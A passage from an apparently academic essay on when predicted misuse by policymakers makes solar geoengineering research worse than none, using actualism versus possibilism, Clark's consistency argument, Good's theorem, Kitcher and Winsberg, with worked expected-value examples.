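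The threshold is less helpful. Lawford-Smith sets it low when a lot is at stake. She says that if she had a 40% chance of finishing a marathon, she would not be obliged to run it to get colleagues to give $1,000 to charity, but she would be obliged to run it to stop a kidnapper from torturing and killing her friends. That seems right, because her friends would be no worse off if she tried and failed. But if the researcher finishes her work and the policymaker misuses it, the result is worse than if she had never tried. High stakes can therefore make a 40% chance reckless for the researcher. Even when a good outcome is accessible, she has to compare the possible gain with the possible loss.

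### What influence changes

So far, the policymaker would have misused the research whatever the researcher did. Now suppose that he would misuse it only because he doesn't understand it. If she didn't testify to his committee, he would inject particles in only one hemisphere. If she spent several months testifying, he would balance the injections between the hemispheres and run the programme well. Spending that time subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, so finishing the research and testifying is worth 9.

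He would still be choosing freely, and his conduct wouldn't become hers. But she now has another option, and if she took it, he would respond differently. Possibilists and actualists agree about this too, provided that she would actually testify. Both say she ought to finish the research and testify, because 9 is more than 5.

But suppose she finds committee hearings tedious and, once she had finished the research, would freely skip them, and the policymaker would then misuse the results. Finishing would in fact lead to 0, so Goldman's earlier actualist principle, G*, implies that she ought to abandon the work. A possibilist says that she ought to finish and testify, since both are up to her. The original disagreement returns because the relevant prediction is now about the researcher herself. She can cite the policymaker's failings as a reason to stop only to the extent that she couldn't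 correct them.

| View | He would misuse it whatever she did | He would use it well if she testified, and she would | He would use it well if she testified, but she wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actualism (Goldman's G*) | Abandon | Finish and testify | Abandon |
| Individual possibilism | Abandon | Finish and testify | Finish and testify |
| Securitism | Abandon | Finish and testify if she can secure it now | Finish and testify if she can secure it now; otherwise abandon |
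| Strict group possibilism | Finish | Finish, without testifying | Finish, without testifying |

Influence is usually a matter of degree. If her testimony would give him a probability *q* of using the research well, finishing and testifying is worth 10*q* − 1, which exceeds 5 only if *q* is above 60%. Raising the chance from 10% to 50% would be remarkable for one witness, but it still wouldn't be enough. An individual possibilist may assume that she will turn up to every hearing, but not that the policymaker will listen.

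Strict group possibilism gives the oddest answers in the table. In the best joint plan, the researcher finishes her work and the policymaker uses it well without any prompting, which is worth 10. Testifying would reduce this to 9. So her part in the best plan is to finish the research and stay away from the hearings. He would then misuse it. A group possibilist could avoid this by letting her plan for the prompting he will need. But then she would be planning around his failings, and it is hard to see why she should plan around the failings she can correct but ignore the ones she can't.

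## Do arguments about solar geoengineering research assume the same conduct throughout?

A researcher who plans around what policymakers would actually do needs to predict how they would behave both if she finished her work and if she didn't. She can easily imagine responsible governments in one case and irresponsible ones in the other without noticing. Clark argues that people on both sides of the debate over solar geoengineering have done this.

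Clark distinguishes two assumptions about the future. Under full compliance, everyone relevant does what morality requires from now on. Under partial compliance, some people don't. She is mainly thinking of the energy transition, so for her, complying means helping to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement's goals without violating a more important moral demand. But she says her arguments don't depend on exactly how broadly we define compliance, so we can also count using SAI well as part of it.

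Both assumptions appear in one passage of a 2021 report by the US National Academies, the first major report to recommend federal funding for geoengineering research. According to the report, some people want to explore geoengineering because countries aren't cutting emissions, removing carbon and adapting fast enough, which is a worry about partial compliance. The report adds that even vigorous efforts might fall short, which could be true even if everybody complied.

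Clark's first test is accuracy: the assumptions behind an argument about what to do now should be roughly true. Her other test is consistency. Someone who assumes that governments will behave badly at one stage of an argument should assume it at every stage, unless she has a good reason to change. Some invented values show what can go wrong:

| | Research | No research |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers comply | 5 | 0 |
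| Policymakers fail | −25 | −30 |

On these values, research is better by 5 however policymakers behave. But an advocate could compare a world without research in which governments let emissions continue (−30) with a world with research in which they behave admirably (5), and claim a gain of 35. A critic could compare a world in which research is misused (−25) with a world without research in which governments cut emissions on time (0), and claim a loss of 25. Both mix the effect of research, which is worth 5, with the effect of better conduct, which is worth 30.

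If misused research is worth −40 instead of −25, research is still better by 5 when policymakers comply, but it is worse by 10 when they fail. Assuming the same conduct throughout is then no longer enough to decide whether to fund the research, because the funder also needs to predict that conduct accurately.

"Policymakers will fail" is also too vague a prediction to assign a probability to. Clark imagines ten people building a dam to hold back a flood, five of whom won't do their share. If the five sit around drinking coffee, the others can finish the dam by working harder, and the flood would be bad enough to make this worthwhile. But if the five steal materials at night and break down each new section, the others may do better to abandon the dam and prepare for the flood individually, even though that would be costly.

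A government whose only fault is cutting its emissions too slowly is like the coffee drinkers, since SAI could offset some of the resulting warming, and its conduct might fit the −25 in the table. An oil company that cites the research to fight climate regulation is more like the saboteurs, and its active obstruction might fit the −40.

### Advocates who expect too much

David Keith has argued that SAI would deserve research even under full compliance. In a 2021 New York Times op-ed, which Clark discusses, he imagined the world eliminating its emissions by 2050. Temperatures would soon stop rising, but heat waves and storms like today's would continue, the sea would keep rising, and the poor would suffer most.

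A related argument is that SAI would let even well-meaning countries make the energy transition more slowly, giving them more time to retrain workers and redesign power grids. Clark adds that this argument couldn't justify slowing down now, because the technology isn't ready. Countries that slowed down now would be relying on a remedy that might never become available.

These arguments are consistent, but Clark thinks we can't use them to decide what to do, because governments are not complying. When she wrote, current policies pointed to 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century. If misused research is worth −40, research could be a mistake in our world even if Keith is right about a compliant one. Clark still sees some use in assuming compliance. If SAI would be worth having to protect the poor, we know what to aim for and can blame anyone who uses it to prolong the high-emission lives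 of the rich.

This is a little unfair to Keith, who has also argued for research on the assumption that governments will fail. If both of his arguments succeed, research is better in both rows of the table. He then doesn't need to predict how governments will behave, provided that research doesn't itself affect their behavior.

Keith's argument from failure, made with Joshua Horton in a 2016 chapter, concerns the global poor. Hourdequin (2018) sets it out in steps in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*. Rich countries have gained most from fossil fuels, while poor countries suffer most from the warming. This is unfair, so somebody ought to reduce the harm. Cutting emissions won't do so in the near term, and its costs would fall hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income on energy. Adaptation works only locally, and poor places can least afford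 it. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is cheaper and works globally. Horton and Keith conclude that there is a prima facie obligation, which other considerations could outweigh, to research SAI in the interest of developing countries.

Hourdequin objects that the costs don't have to fall on the poor. Rich countries could pay for adaptation elsewhere or take on more of the emissions cuts. Horton and Keith seem to assume that rich countries won't, presumably because they don't care enough. But if rich countries care so little, it's unclear why they would develop SAI with the poor in mind.

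Clark thinks Horton and Keith have an answer. They said that people pursuing their own interests through SAI might help the rest of the world as "a virtual by-product", not that rich countries would put the poor first. A rich country gets little in return for paying for another country's flood defences, whereas cooling the planet would protect it and unavoidably cool other countries too. Self-interest could therefore lead it to refuse to pay for the flood defences but still cool the planet.

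That answers the charge of inconsistency against them, but whether the poor would benefit is an empirical question. Clark mentions research suggesting that SAI could increase the risk of malaria in some developing countries, though she suspects that it could easily be better for the poor than unchecked warming. Horton and Keith also say that the intervention must be "properly designed", and a selfish government would design it for its own benefit. In *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, McLaren asks researchers to study scenarios in which countries have motives other than reducing climate damage, and points to the interests of military and security organisations. A programme with strategic aims would be less likely to benefit the poor as a by-product.

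The reply from self-interest also creates a new difficulty. If cheap cooling protects a selfish country from the worst of the warming, the country has less reason to keep paying for mitigation. Clark therefore thinks Horton and Keith should expect even slower emissions cuts once SAI is available. This is the moral hazard objection, the claim that research will lead governments or publics to cut emissions less than they should. Clark quotes Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who liked geoengineering because it promised to deal with global warming for a few billion dollars a year. The objection might lower Horton and Keith's −25 to something closer to −40, but it doesn't refute their argument.

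Hourdequin's main complaint still stands. She thinks it is paternalistic for experts in rich countries to decide, without asking, that SAI research is what the poor need. She cites interviews that Wylie Carr and Christopher Preston conducted with people from the South Pacific, the North American Arctic and sub-Saharan Africa. Many didn't rule out the research, but their overriding concern was that it could further weaken their peoples' control over their own future. Benefiting people by accident doesn't address that concern. Svoboda and colleagues (2019) agree in *The potential for climate engineering with stratospheric sulfate aerosol* that SAI carries its own risks of injustice, but they still see a strong case for research, especially into how people might use SAI to reduce the injustice that emissions cause.

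Advocates can also be too optimistic about what happens after deployment. Catriona McKinnon's 2020 essay *The Panglossian Politics of the Geoclique* takes its title from Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who insists that all is for the best. Clark cites it for the worry that governments would stop a long deployment too early and cause very fast warming. Anyone who replies that governments would keep the programme going, or wind it down gradually, is assuming many decades of competence and co-operation from governments that advocates don't trust to close coal plants.

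### Opponents who expect too much

In January 2022 more than 60 academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. On its page *Non-Use Agreement*, the campaign asks governments not to give the technology public funding, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or support it in international institutions. Clark takes her main example of an inconsistent opponent from this campaign. She attributes her quotations to a letter by the signatories, but cites *Solar geoengineering*, a journal article by Biermann, Oomen and 14 colleagues (2022). The climate scholar Mike Hulme explains in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* that the call draws on this article.

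Biermann and colleagues believe that nobody could govern planetary SAI fairly under the present international system. Governments would have to agree on where to inject, how much to cool, for how long, and who should compensate whom. Since the poorest countries have the most to lose, they would need real control, including a collective veto. Biermann and colleagues see little evidence that powerful countries would give them that control. The United States and Russia would be unlikely to accept one vote per country, and the UN Security Council can't act against any of its five permanent members. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal for the UN just to assess geoengineering.

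Yet Clark quotes the same article's claim that decarbonisation "is feasible if the right steps are taken". She asks why, if the world order is unfit to govern SAI, we should think it can decarbonise at anything like the required speed.

One answer is that controlling SAI fairly is a different task from cutting emissions. Fair control requires countries to choose a single global temperature together, and somebody has to be able to enforce that choice against countries that disagree. Countries can cut emissions separately, and each country's cuts do some good even if others lag behind. The same governments, with the same motives, might therefore cut emissions but fail to control SAI fairly. Horton and Keith argue in a similar way when they say that a selfish country would pay for cooling but not for other people's adaptation, so they cannot consistently object when their opponents reason this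 way too.

But "feasible" is the wrong word here, because it describes what governments could do, while the doubts about governing SAI mostly concern what they would agree to. One can consistently say that governments could decarbonise but would misuse SAI. However, someone who opposes research because she thinks it would make things worse needs to know what governments would do without it. If she compares the best they could do without SAI with what they would probably do with it, she is reasoning as a group possibilist about mitigation and as an actualist about geoengineering.

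Biermann and colleagues allow for bad conduct on emissions. They warn that energy companies and oil-dependent countries could use the prospect of SAI to delay decarbonisation. They thought this risk was especially high when they wrote, because so many countries were announcing net-zero targets that the delay could undermine. Those announcements give some reason to expect emissions cuts, but the same companies could still resist the targets if nobody researched SAI.

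If countries can't agree on how to use SAI, can they agree not to use it? Biermann and colleagues point out that governments have already banned mining in Antarctica and emitting substances that damage the ozone layer. The non-use agreement they propose could also begin with a few like-minded governments and would bind only those that signed. That seems reasonable, since it is easier for a country to refrain from something than to run it jointly with everyone else. But they also fear that a few countries could deploy SAI alone, and those countries would have the least reason to sign. A full account of the world without publicly funded research therefore has to include some chance that somebody deploys a poorly understood version anyway.

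Clark also describes a consistent way to oppose research. An opponent could expect governments to cut emissions too slowly even without SAI, expect them to delay further if it were available, and judge SAI with the extra delay to be worse than the original delay without SAI. The version of the table with −40 represents this view. Clark thinks this is the right comparison to argue about.

### Arming the future

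More than a decade before Clark, Stephen Gardiner raised similar doubts about the argument that had made research respectable. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called the hope of decisive emissions cuts "a pious wish" and proposed looking into sulphate injection. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

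1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change, but there has been little progress and there is little reason to expect more soon.
2. If this continues, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it.
4. They won't be able to choose it unless serious research starts soon.
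5. So we should start the research.

Gardiner objects that people who argue in this way have given up on mitigation, adaptation, compensation and even a more extensive research programme, yet expect modest geoengineering research to succeed. "If things are really so bad", he asks, why should it have better prospects? Its advocates can answer that it is much cheaper. A government that won't spend trillions on new energy systems might well spend millions on atmospheric chemistry. But the lower cost explains only why the research might happen, and gives no reason to expect governments to save the results for an emergency.

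Gardiner makes a similar point about a proposal by Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, to allow research while scientists agreed among themselves not to test or deploy anything. He asks what would stop a rogue scientist or government from using the published results. The proposal depends on people outside the agreement following it too.

Gardiner also thinks the argument takes too little account of who is responsible for the emergency. He sees an important difference between preparing for an emergency and preparing for one that your own moral failure will cause. If we put later generations in such an emergency, he thinks we would owe them much more than research, perhaps a very large compensation fund. He compares the argument to a family deciding to take its children out of school now and train them for combat, in case climate change leads to social collapse.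 Fighting for survival might be better than starving, but if the family devoted itself to combat training today, it would be evading its responsibility to prevent the collapse.

In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) argues against Gardiner that if we really had to choose between a climate catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, we ought to geoengineer. He adds that the researchers needn't be guilty of any moral failure. They may be campaigning for better policies while foreseeing that they won't persuade enough people. Gardiner's family is a poor comparison for such researchers, who could study SAI and still do their share of prevention.

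### When research changes the prediction

Gardiner's most damaging objection is that Crutzen's side treats the chance of an emergency as if research couldn't affect it. If research encourages governments to put off mitigation, it could help cause the emergency that was supposed to justify the research.

This would also give critics a good reason to make different predictions about governments with and without research. They can do so consistently if research would itself change what governments do. Clark calls this a "special pessimism" about SAI and says that anyone who holds it has to justify it. Critics can say that voters would care less about mitigation once SAI had made climate damage less visible. But SAI could also reduce the cost of adaptation and leave more money and labour for cutting emissions. Clark thinks the question is unsettled, and studies of how people respond have had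 mixed results.

The possibility matters a great deal to the arithmetic. Go back to the original table, in which research is better by 5 whether policymakers comply or fail. Suppose that they have a 50% chance of complying without research, but only a 20% chance with it:

- **Research** is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−25) = −19.
- **No research** is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−30) = −15.

Research is now the worse choice, even though it would be better if policymakers were certain to comply and also if they were certain to fail. Keith therefore can't avoid making predictions just by showing that research is better in both cases. He also has to show that research wouldn't cause policymakers to fail when they would otherwise have complied, or at least not often enough to matter.

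Critics, too, have to show more than they sometimes suppose, namely that research would weaken mitigation by enough to outweigh the benefit of the research. If research reduced the chance of compliance only to 40%, doing it would be worth −13, which is still better than doing none. On these values, research is worse than none only if it lowers the chance by more than about 17 percentage points, because complying is worth 30 points more than failing and research itself adds 5. Clark likewise complains that people in the moral hazard debate often argue as though research must stop if it would lead to any further wrongdoing.

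### Assuming that the powerful will follow their interests

Clark also proposes an assumption for both sides to share. She starts from the philosopher Mark Budolfson's principle that a climate policy is infeasible if it requires a nation to act against the interests of its current citizens. She thinks this is inaccurate, because leaders are often corrupt or have perverse incentives, and a country may have no single interest. Her alternative, Noncompliance of the Powerful, is that the people and organisations with the most political power will keep doing whatever they believe is good for them.

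This has some clear advantages. It allows for people who are wrong about what is good for them, and for changes in who has power. It also directs attention to the people with the most influence on policy. Clark cites Martin Gilens's finding that, in the United States, policies ordinary citizens support tend to fail when the economic elite doesn't support them. And it covers private companies, which a theory about nations could miss. Clark (2025) notes that solar geoengineering start-ups are going ahead despite widespread criticism, which may even encourage them.

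But we can predict very little from the assumption until we know what powerful people think their interests are. An oil executive may see SAI as a way to keep selling oil, while an insurer may want both SAI and rapid emissions cuts because floods are expensive. Both would be following their perceived interests, and we can't infer from the assumption which of them would win. The assumption also doesn't guarantee noncompliance, despite its name. If clean energy became cheap enough, powerful people might do what morality requires because it was profitable.

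Clark's objection to Budolfson is also a problem for her own view. She says it would be a mistake to predict self-interested behaviour from dam builders who make all their decisions with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. But people who decide at random aren't pursuing even a mistaken idea of their own interests. If some governments behave like this, Clark's assumption is inaccurate too.

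Clark's assumption is best understood as a warning against wishful thinking, and she says that powerful people can't use it to excuse themselves. It needs to be supplemented with detailed predictions about particular people, and Clark leaves much of that work to sociologists and political scientists. Her own scenarios, in which governments either go without SAI or use it to delay mitigation and serve the rich, are only one possible set of predictions. She accepts that someone could share her assumption but reject these scenarios, and notes that they leave out schemes for governing SAI that might change what powerful people find worthwhile.

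McLaren's essay goes further and concludes that more research can be ethically justified but needs comprehensive governance. *Beware the Toll dodgers* (2026) defends the Tollgate Principles, a set of ethics-centred rules for geoengineering, against people who would dismiss them. On Clark's assumption, however, powerful people will follow such rules only if they think it is in their interest, so anyone who relies on them must also explain who would enforce them.

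### What counts as failing?

The table's rows have another problem. Whether policymakers comply depends on how fast they ought to cut emissions, and the availability of SAI might change that. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, shows that many advocates are committed to saying it does. They argue that governments should adopt policies that reduce costs, and that safe SAI would reduce the costs of warming. But a slower energy transition would also cost less if SAI could prevent the consequences, so the same reasoning supports using SAI and cutting emissions more slowly. Clark thinks the argument from the interests of the poor has the same implication, since poor people benefit from steel, concrete and shipping, which are still carbon-intensive.

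Economists' models give this result too. Integrated assessment models combine the economy and the climate to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, or the policy with the greatest overall benefit. When modellers add solar geoengineering, the recommended emissions rise. Clark calculates from a study by Heutel and colleagues that the increase totals about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Another such study acknowledges that its "centralized, benevolent decision-maker is a fiction". The models therefore describe something close to full compliance, and their recommendations don't automatically apply to governments that would misuse the technology.

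Nearly everyone in the debate says that SAI must not delay mitigation, but Clark points out that they measure delay against different baselines. Suppose, with invented dates, that without SAI governments ought to reach net zero in 2050 but would reach it in 2080. With SAI, the cheapest plan would reach it in 2065, but governments would take until 2085. Governments would then reach net zero 5 years later than they would have without SAI. They would be 35 years late instead of 30 by the standard of what they ought to have done without SAI. But they would be only 20 years late by the standard of the cheapest plan that includes SAI, so they would seem to have come closer to doing what they should.

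Clark rejects the slower timetable, though she doesn't oppose research or rule out deployment. Extra emissions would leave later generations with more carbon dioxide to remove, and until they had removed it, they would have to keep injecting particles or face very fast warming. She compares this dependence to addiction. Capturing 30 billion tonnes a year directly from the air, an upper-end estimate in some models, would take about 300 exajoules, more than half of the world's current energy use. An advocate who accepts the slower timetable could agree with her about all the dates and still say that governments behaved better with SAI than without it, while Clark would say they behaved worse.

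## When does predicted misuse make research worse than no research?

Whatever we count as misusing SAI, a funder needs to know how much misuse would make the research a mistake.

In a simple invented example, SAI has a 20% chance of being safe. Deploying it is worth 10 if it is safe and −10 if it isn't, and not deploying it is worth 0. Research costs nothing and would show for certain whether SAI is safe. Without research, deploying has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, so sensible governments would not deploy and would get 0. With research, they would deploy only if SAI proved safe, for an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, which is 2 more than they would get without research.

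### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it rationally. He wasn't quite the first to argue this way. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and also sets out Good's proof. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of getting result *k*, multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. Then:

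Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The agent on the left sees the result and then picks the best act for it. The agent on the right picks one act in advance and does it whatever the result would have been. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can still do the same thing after every result, and it is larger unless a single act is best for every result. In the SAI example, the left side is 2 + 0 = 2. The right side is 0, because deploying gives 2 − 8 = −6 and not deploying gives 0.

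Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes the agent is certain she will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best act. He imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst option. She has the same problem as Professor Procrastinate, so actualists and possibilists would disagree about whether she should look at a result that would lead her to choose worse.

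A research council can have this problem without having any such weakness itself, because governments will decide what to do with the results. A government may misread the results, or it may understand them and want something the council thinks is wrong.

Gathering the information must also leave everything else unchanged. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. Research on SAI could likewise change the situation by affecting how other people act. If governments cut emissions more slowly while they waited for the results, the research would have done some harm even if its results were perfectly accurate.

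Winsberg calls both kinds of harm "unGoodian costs". He points out that opponents of the research have to believe in at least one of them, since the research costs very little compared with what is at stake.

### How much misuse is too much?

Suppose that governments would always deploy SAI after a good result, but would also deploy it after a bad one with probability *m*. Research is then worth:

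0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × *m* × (−10) = 2 − 8*m*

This is negative if *m* is above 0.25. The threshold depends heavily on how likely SAI is to be safe. If it had a 50% chance of being safe, research would be worth 5 − 5*m*, which is never negative. If it had only a 2% chance, research would be worth 0.2 − 9.8*m*, which is negative if *m* is above about 0.02. So someone who thinks SAI is very unlikely to be safe can reasonably object to research even if she trusts governments quite a lot.

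However, research with a negative value can still be better than no research, because governments might deploy SAI without it. Let *d* be the probability that they would. They wouldn't know whether it was safe, so the world without research is worth −6*d*. If *m* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, doing the research is worth −2 and not doing it is worth −2.4. Research is then the better choice, even though *m* is twice the threshold of 0.25.

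Now let *c* be the cost of any weakening of mitigation that research would cause. It covers only the extra weakening, since governments that would have cut emissions too slowly anyway do so in both cases. Research is better than no research if and only if:

2 − 8*m* − *c* > −6*d*

With *m* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4, research is better only if *c* is below 0.4. For other values, let *p* be the chance that SAI is safe, *B* the benefit of deploying it if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't. The general condition is:

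*pB* − (1 − *p*)*Hm* − *c* > *d*[*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*]

It helps to rearrange the version with numbers:

2(1 − *d*) > 8(*m* − *d*) + *c*

The left side is the gain from research if SAI is safe, because governments would then certainly deploy it instead of doing so with probability *d*. The right side is the harm research does by making unsafe deployment more likely, plus the harm to mitigation. If *c* is zero, research can be worse than none only if *m* is higher than *d*, meaning that governments would be more likely to deploy SAI after learning it was unsafe than if there had been no research. It isn't enough that they would sometimes ignore evidence that SAI is unsafe, because they might have deployed it without the research too.

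Research into solar geoengineering could make its unjustified use more likely. A research programme would produce working equipment as well as a verdict on safety, and it might create companies that wanted to sell the equipment. According to Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*, critics also worry about "normalization", in which people come to treat solar geoengineering as one climate response among others and so become more likely to use it even if the evidence doesn't justify it.

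Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, doubt that Good's theorem is always true, and argue that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. By this standard, research is useful to the extent that it makes deployment depend on whether SAI is safe. If governments would deploy SAI whatever the researchers found, *m* would be 1 and research would be worth −6, the same as deploying SAI blindly.

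We can also use the condition to see what happens when people change their assumptions about governments halfway through an argument, as Clark accuses both sides of doing. In the table, *c* is 0.3 wherever research weakens mitigation.

| Assumption about governments | *m* | *d* | *c* | Research | No research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They behave as well as they could | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| They fail only if there is research | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −2.3 | 0 |
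| They fail only if there is no research | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | −2.4 |
| They fail either way | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.4 |

A strict group possibilist would assume the best conduct, which sets *m*, *d* and *c* to zero. Good's theorem then guarantees that free research does no harm, whatever the other numbers are. Someone who predicts failure only after research keeps realistic values for *m* and *c* but sets *d* to zero. This turns a slight advantage for research, 0.1, into a loss of 2.3. An advocate who predicts failure only without research makes the opposite mistake and claims a gain of 4.4.

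A critic may have a good reason to set *d* close to zero, though, if SAI would take years of research to deploy. Without that research, governments couldn't deploy it, whatever their intentions. Research in Clark's sense would bring deployment within reach, so it would presumably make some difference to what governments can do. But Winsberg thinks existing technology could probably deliver SAI, in which case forgoing research would do little to prevent deployment.

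### Kitcher on research into group differences

The best-known case for predicting that people will misuse scientific results concerns a different subject. Kitcher, in *Unacceptable Images*, considers research into whether some groups of people are naturally less suited to certain roles, such as whether women are by nature less suited to demanding careers. He imagines a society in which members of an underprivileged group are worse off partly because people used to think them inferior. Most people now deny believing this in public, but traces of the belief survive. Kitcher argues that research would harm the group if the following conditions hold:

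- If the evidence seems to support natural inequality, attitudes to the group will get worse. If it seems to support equality, attitudes will hardly improve.
- Worse attitudes will make the group's lives worse, for instance because governments will cut programmes that help them. Without a real improvement in attitudes, the research will bring the group no notable benefit.
- People will generally think that the evidence for inequality is stronger than it is.
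- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that the most reliable methods would give the hypothesis a probability of about 50%.
- The bias is so strong that most people will treat this indecisive evidence as near proof.

The research, then, has a good chance of harming the underprivileged group and no chance of helping it. Its expected utility for that group is negative, and Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it. He relies on the principle that we shouldn't do things we can expect to make people who are already worse off even worse off, rather than adding up the consequences for everybody.

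The same kind of bias can make research harmful in the SAI example. Suppose a government wouldn't deploy SAI without research, and the research is inconclusive, leaving the chance that SAI is safe at 20%. A rational government still wouldn't deploy it, so it would gain nothing from the research. But a government that mistook the findings for proof of safety would deploy it, at an expected value of −6.

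Kitcher admits that showing how people would react to the evidence would take a lot of detailed sociological work. According to *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022), his original argument fails because some key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that a community can overcome bias through free criticism of its hypotheses and background assumptions.

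Kitcher agrees that open debate sometimes works this way, but he thinks the history of this subject shows it failing. From nineteenth-century skull measurement onwards, one claim of natural inequality after another won wide acceptance until careful work exposed its flaws, and after a pause another took its place. Criticism among scientists also can't do much to stop officials and voters from drawing their own conclusions, and officials and voters matter at least as much in the case of SAI.

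Kitcher nevertheless opposes a ban on the research. He thinks a ban would make prejudice worse, because people would assume that the authorities were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and he doubts that withdrawing public money would work much better. He concludes instead that scientists ought to stop voluntarily, but he doesn't expect them to, because those drawn to the subject are the least likely to accept that the evidence is so easy to misread.

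### Winsberg's defence of public research

Winsberg uses Kitcher's framework to reach the opposite conclusion about SAI. He says that Kitcher's argument depends on deep-seated racism and sexism, which make people overestimate the evidence on one side. He can't think of any real counterpart for SAI. He also considers a different choice, which is whether to support publicly funded research when private research may continue whatever he says. The alternative to public research may therefore be research by people with a financial interest in the result.

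This is what worries him most. He gives the example of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Of the government-funded experiments on low doses, 90% found significant toxic effects, while none of the industry-funded ones found any. Bisphenol A acts like oestrogen, and the industry-sponsored studies tended to use rats that weren't very sensitive to oestrogen, so the difference could arise without fraud. Toxicologists responded by adopting standards for which animals to use.

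Research on SAI is too new to have many such standards. Winsberg expects public support to encourage them, because it would make the work more open and promote collaboration between research groups. The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, in which climate modellers study solar geoengineering, is already part of the larger comparison of climate models on which the IPCC relies. If he is right, public research would lower *m* by making it harder for interested parties to pass off a dangerous technology as safe.

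He also thinks *d* is substantial. SAI is cheap and powerful, and climate change will put many countries under stress, so he sees a significant chance that some country will eventually deploy it alone and badly. He doubts that disappointing results would change that chance much, because finding that SAI helped some regions and damaged others would mainly affect *which* countries were tempted to use it. That puts *m* close to *d*. If both are 0.4, research is better than none by 1.2 − *c*.

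Winsberg goes further and argues that research could bring *m* below *d*. Scientists from different countries who work together may develop shared standards for what is acceptable, which governments may then use as a basis for international rules. His example, from the political scientist David Victor, is joint earthquake research by American and Soviet scientists, which helped their governments negotiate treaties limiting nuclear tests.

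Megan Blomfield has argued that research would make countries less likely to agree on fair rules, because it would show them whether they would gain or lose from SAI. She concludes that research should wait until they have agreed. Winsberg replies that some countries can already make a good guess. Rich Gulf states would probably gain from SAI if the sea rose far enough to threaten them, and so would the United States, which has coastal cities to protect and better ways of coping with changes in rainfall.

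Winsberg is agnostic about whether research would weaken or strengthen mitigation, and he doesn't think the answer matters much, because he expects dangerous warming either way. Bodansky and Parker, in Issues in Science and Technology, say that events have not confirmed the fear that research would weaken mitigation. Winsberg concludes that the greatest risks of SAI are biased research and unilateral deployment, that public research would reduce both, and that modest support is therefore justified. He is willing to assume, as in the example, that deploying SAI on present evidence would have a large negative expected utility, so his argument doesn't depend on SAI turning out well.

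This is a good argument for comparing research with what would happen without it, and critics who ignore *d* have no answer to it. The evidence for his more ambitious claims is weaker. He first says he has no proof and only suspects that public support would reduce bias overall, but by the end of the paper he calls the evidence very strong. His best example also comes from computer modelling, but physical experiments are the ones that bring deployment closer, and by his own account they tend to have more unusual funders.

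The comparison with earthquake research has a similar problem. Better seismology made it easier to detect nuclear tests without making it easier to build a bomb, whereas research on SAI could help countries agree on rules and also show each of them how to deploy it. Winsberg is also too quick to dismiss the harm to mitigation. With *m* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4, a harm to mitigation of 0.5 would make research the worse choice, even though it is only a twentieth of the harm of unsafe deployment.

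### Unknown probabilities, risk and unequal harms

Winsberg himself expects governments to decide about SAI without any scientific consensus on the relevant probabilities. This is a problem for both the arithmetic and Good's theorem. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible theories of how such people should decide. Someone who can say only that the chance of safety is between 10% and 60% has no single expected utility to maximise.

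Small changes in the numbers can also reverse the answer. Suppose *d* is 0.4 and *c* is zero, but a funder knows only that *m* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Research could be worth anything from −0.4 to −3.6, compared with −2.4 for no research. If *m* is exactly 0.5 but SAI has a 10% chance of being safe instead of 20%, the value of research falls to −3.5 and that of no research to −3.2, so research becomes the worse option.

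A funder who can't assign probabilities may still be able to compare them. Suppose she is confident that a bad result wouldn't make governments more likely to deploy SAI than they would have been without research, and that research wouldn't weaken mitigation. Then, unless governments were certain to deploy SAI without it, research does better on average than no research for any values of *p*, *B* and *H* that give SAI some chance of being beneficial. So she can sometimes decide by judging which way research would push governments, without estimating how likely they are to misbehave.

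Kostic (2023), in *On the Utility of Research into Geoengineering Technologies for Risk-avoidant Agents*, replies to Winsberg that Good's result sometimes fails for people who care about avoiding risk as well as about the average outcome. Risk avoidance captures some of the precautionary thinking behind opposition to the research. With *m* at 0.5, *d* at 0.4 and *c* at zero, research raises the chance of the best outcome from 8% to 20%, but also that of the worst from 32% to 40%. Research gives the better average outcome, but someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst could reasonably prefer no research, even if they read the evidence correctly and make the same predictions about governments.

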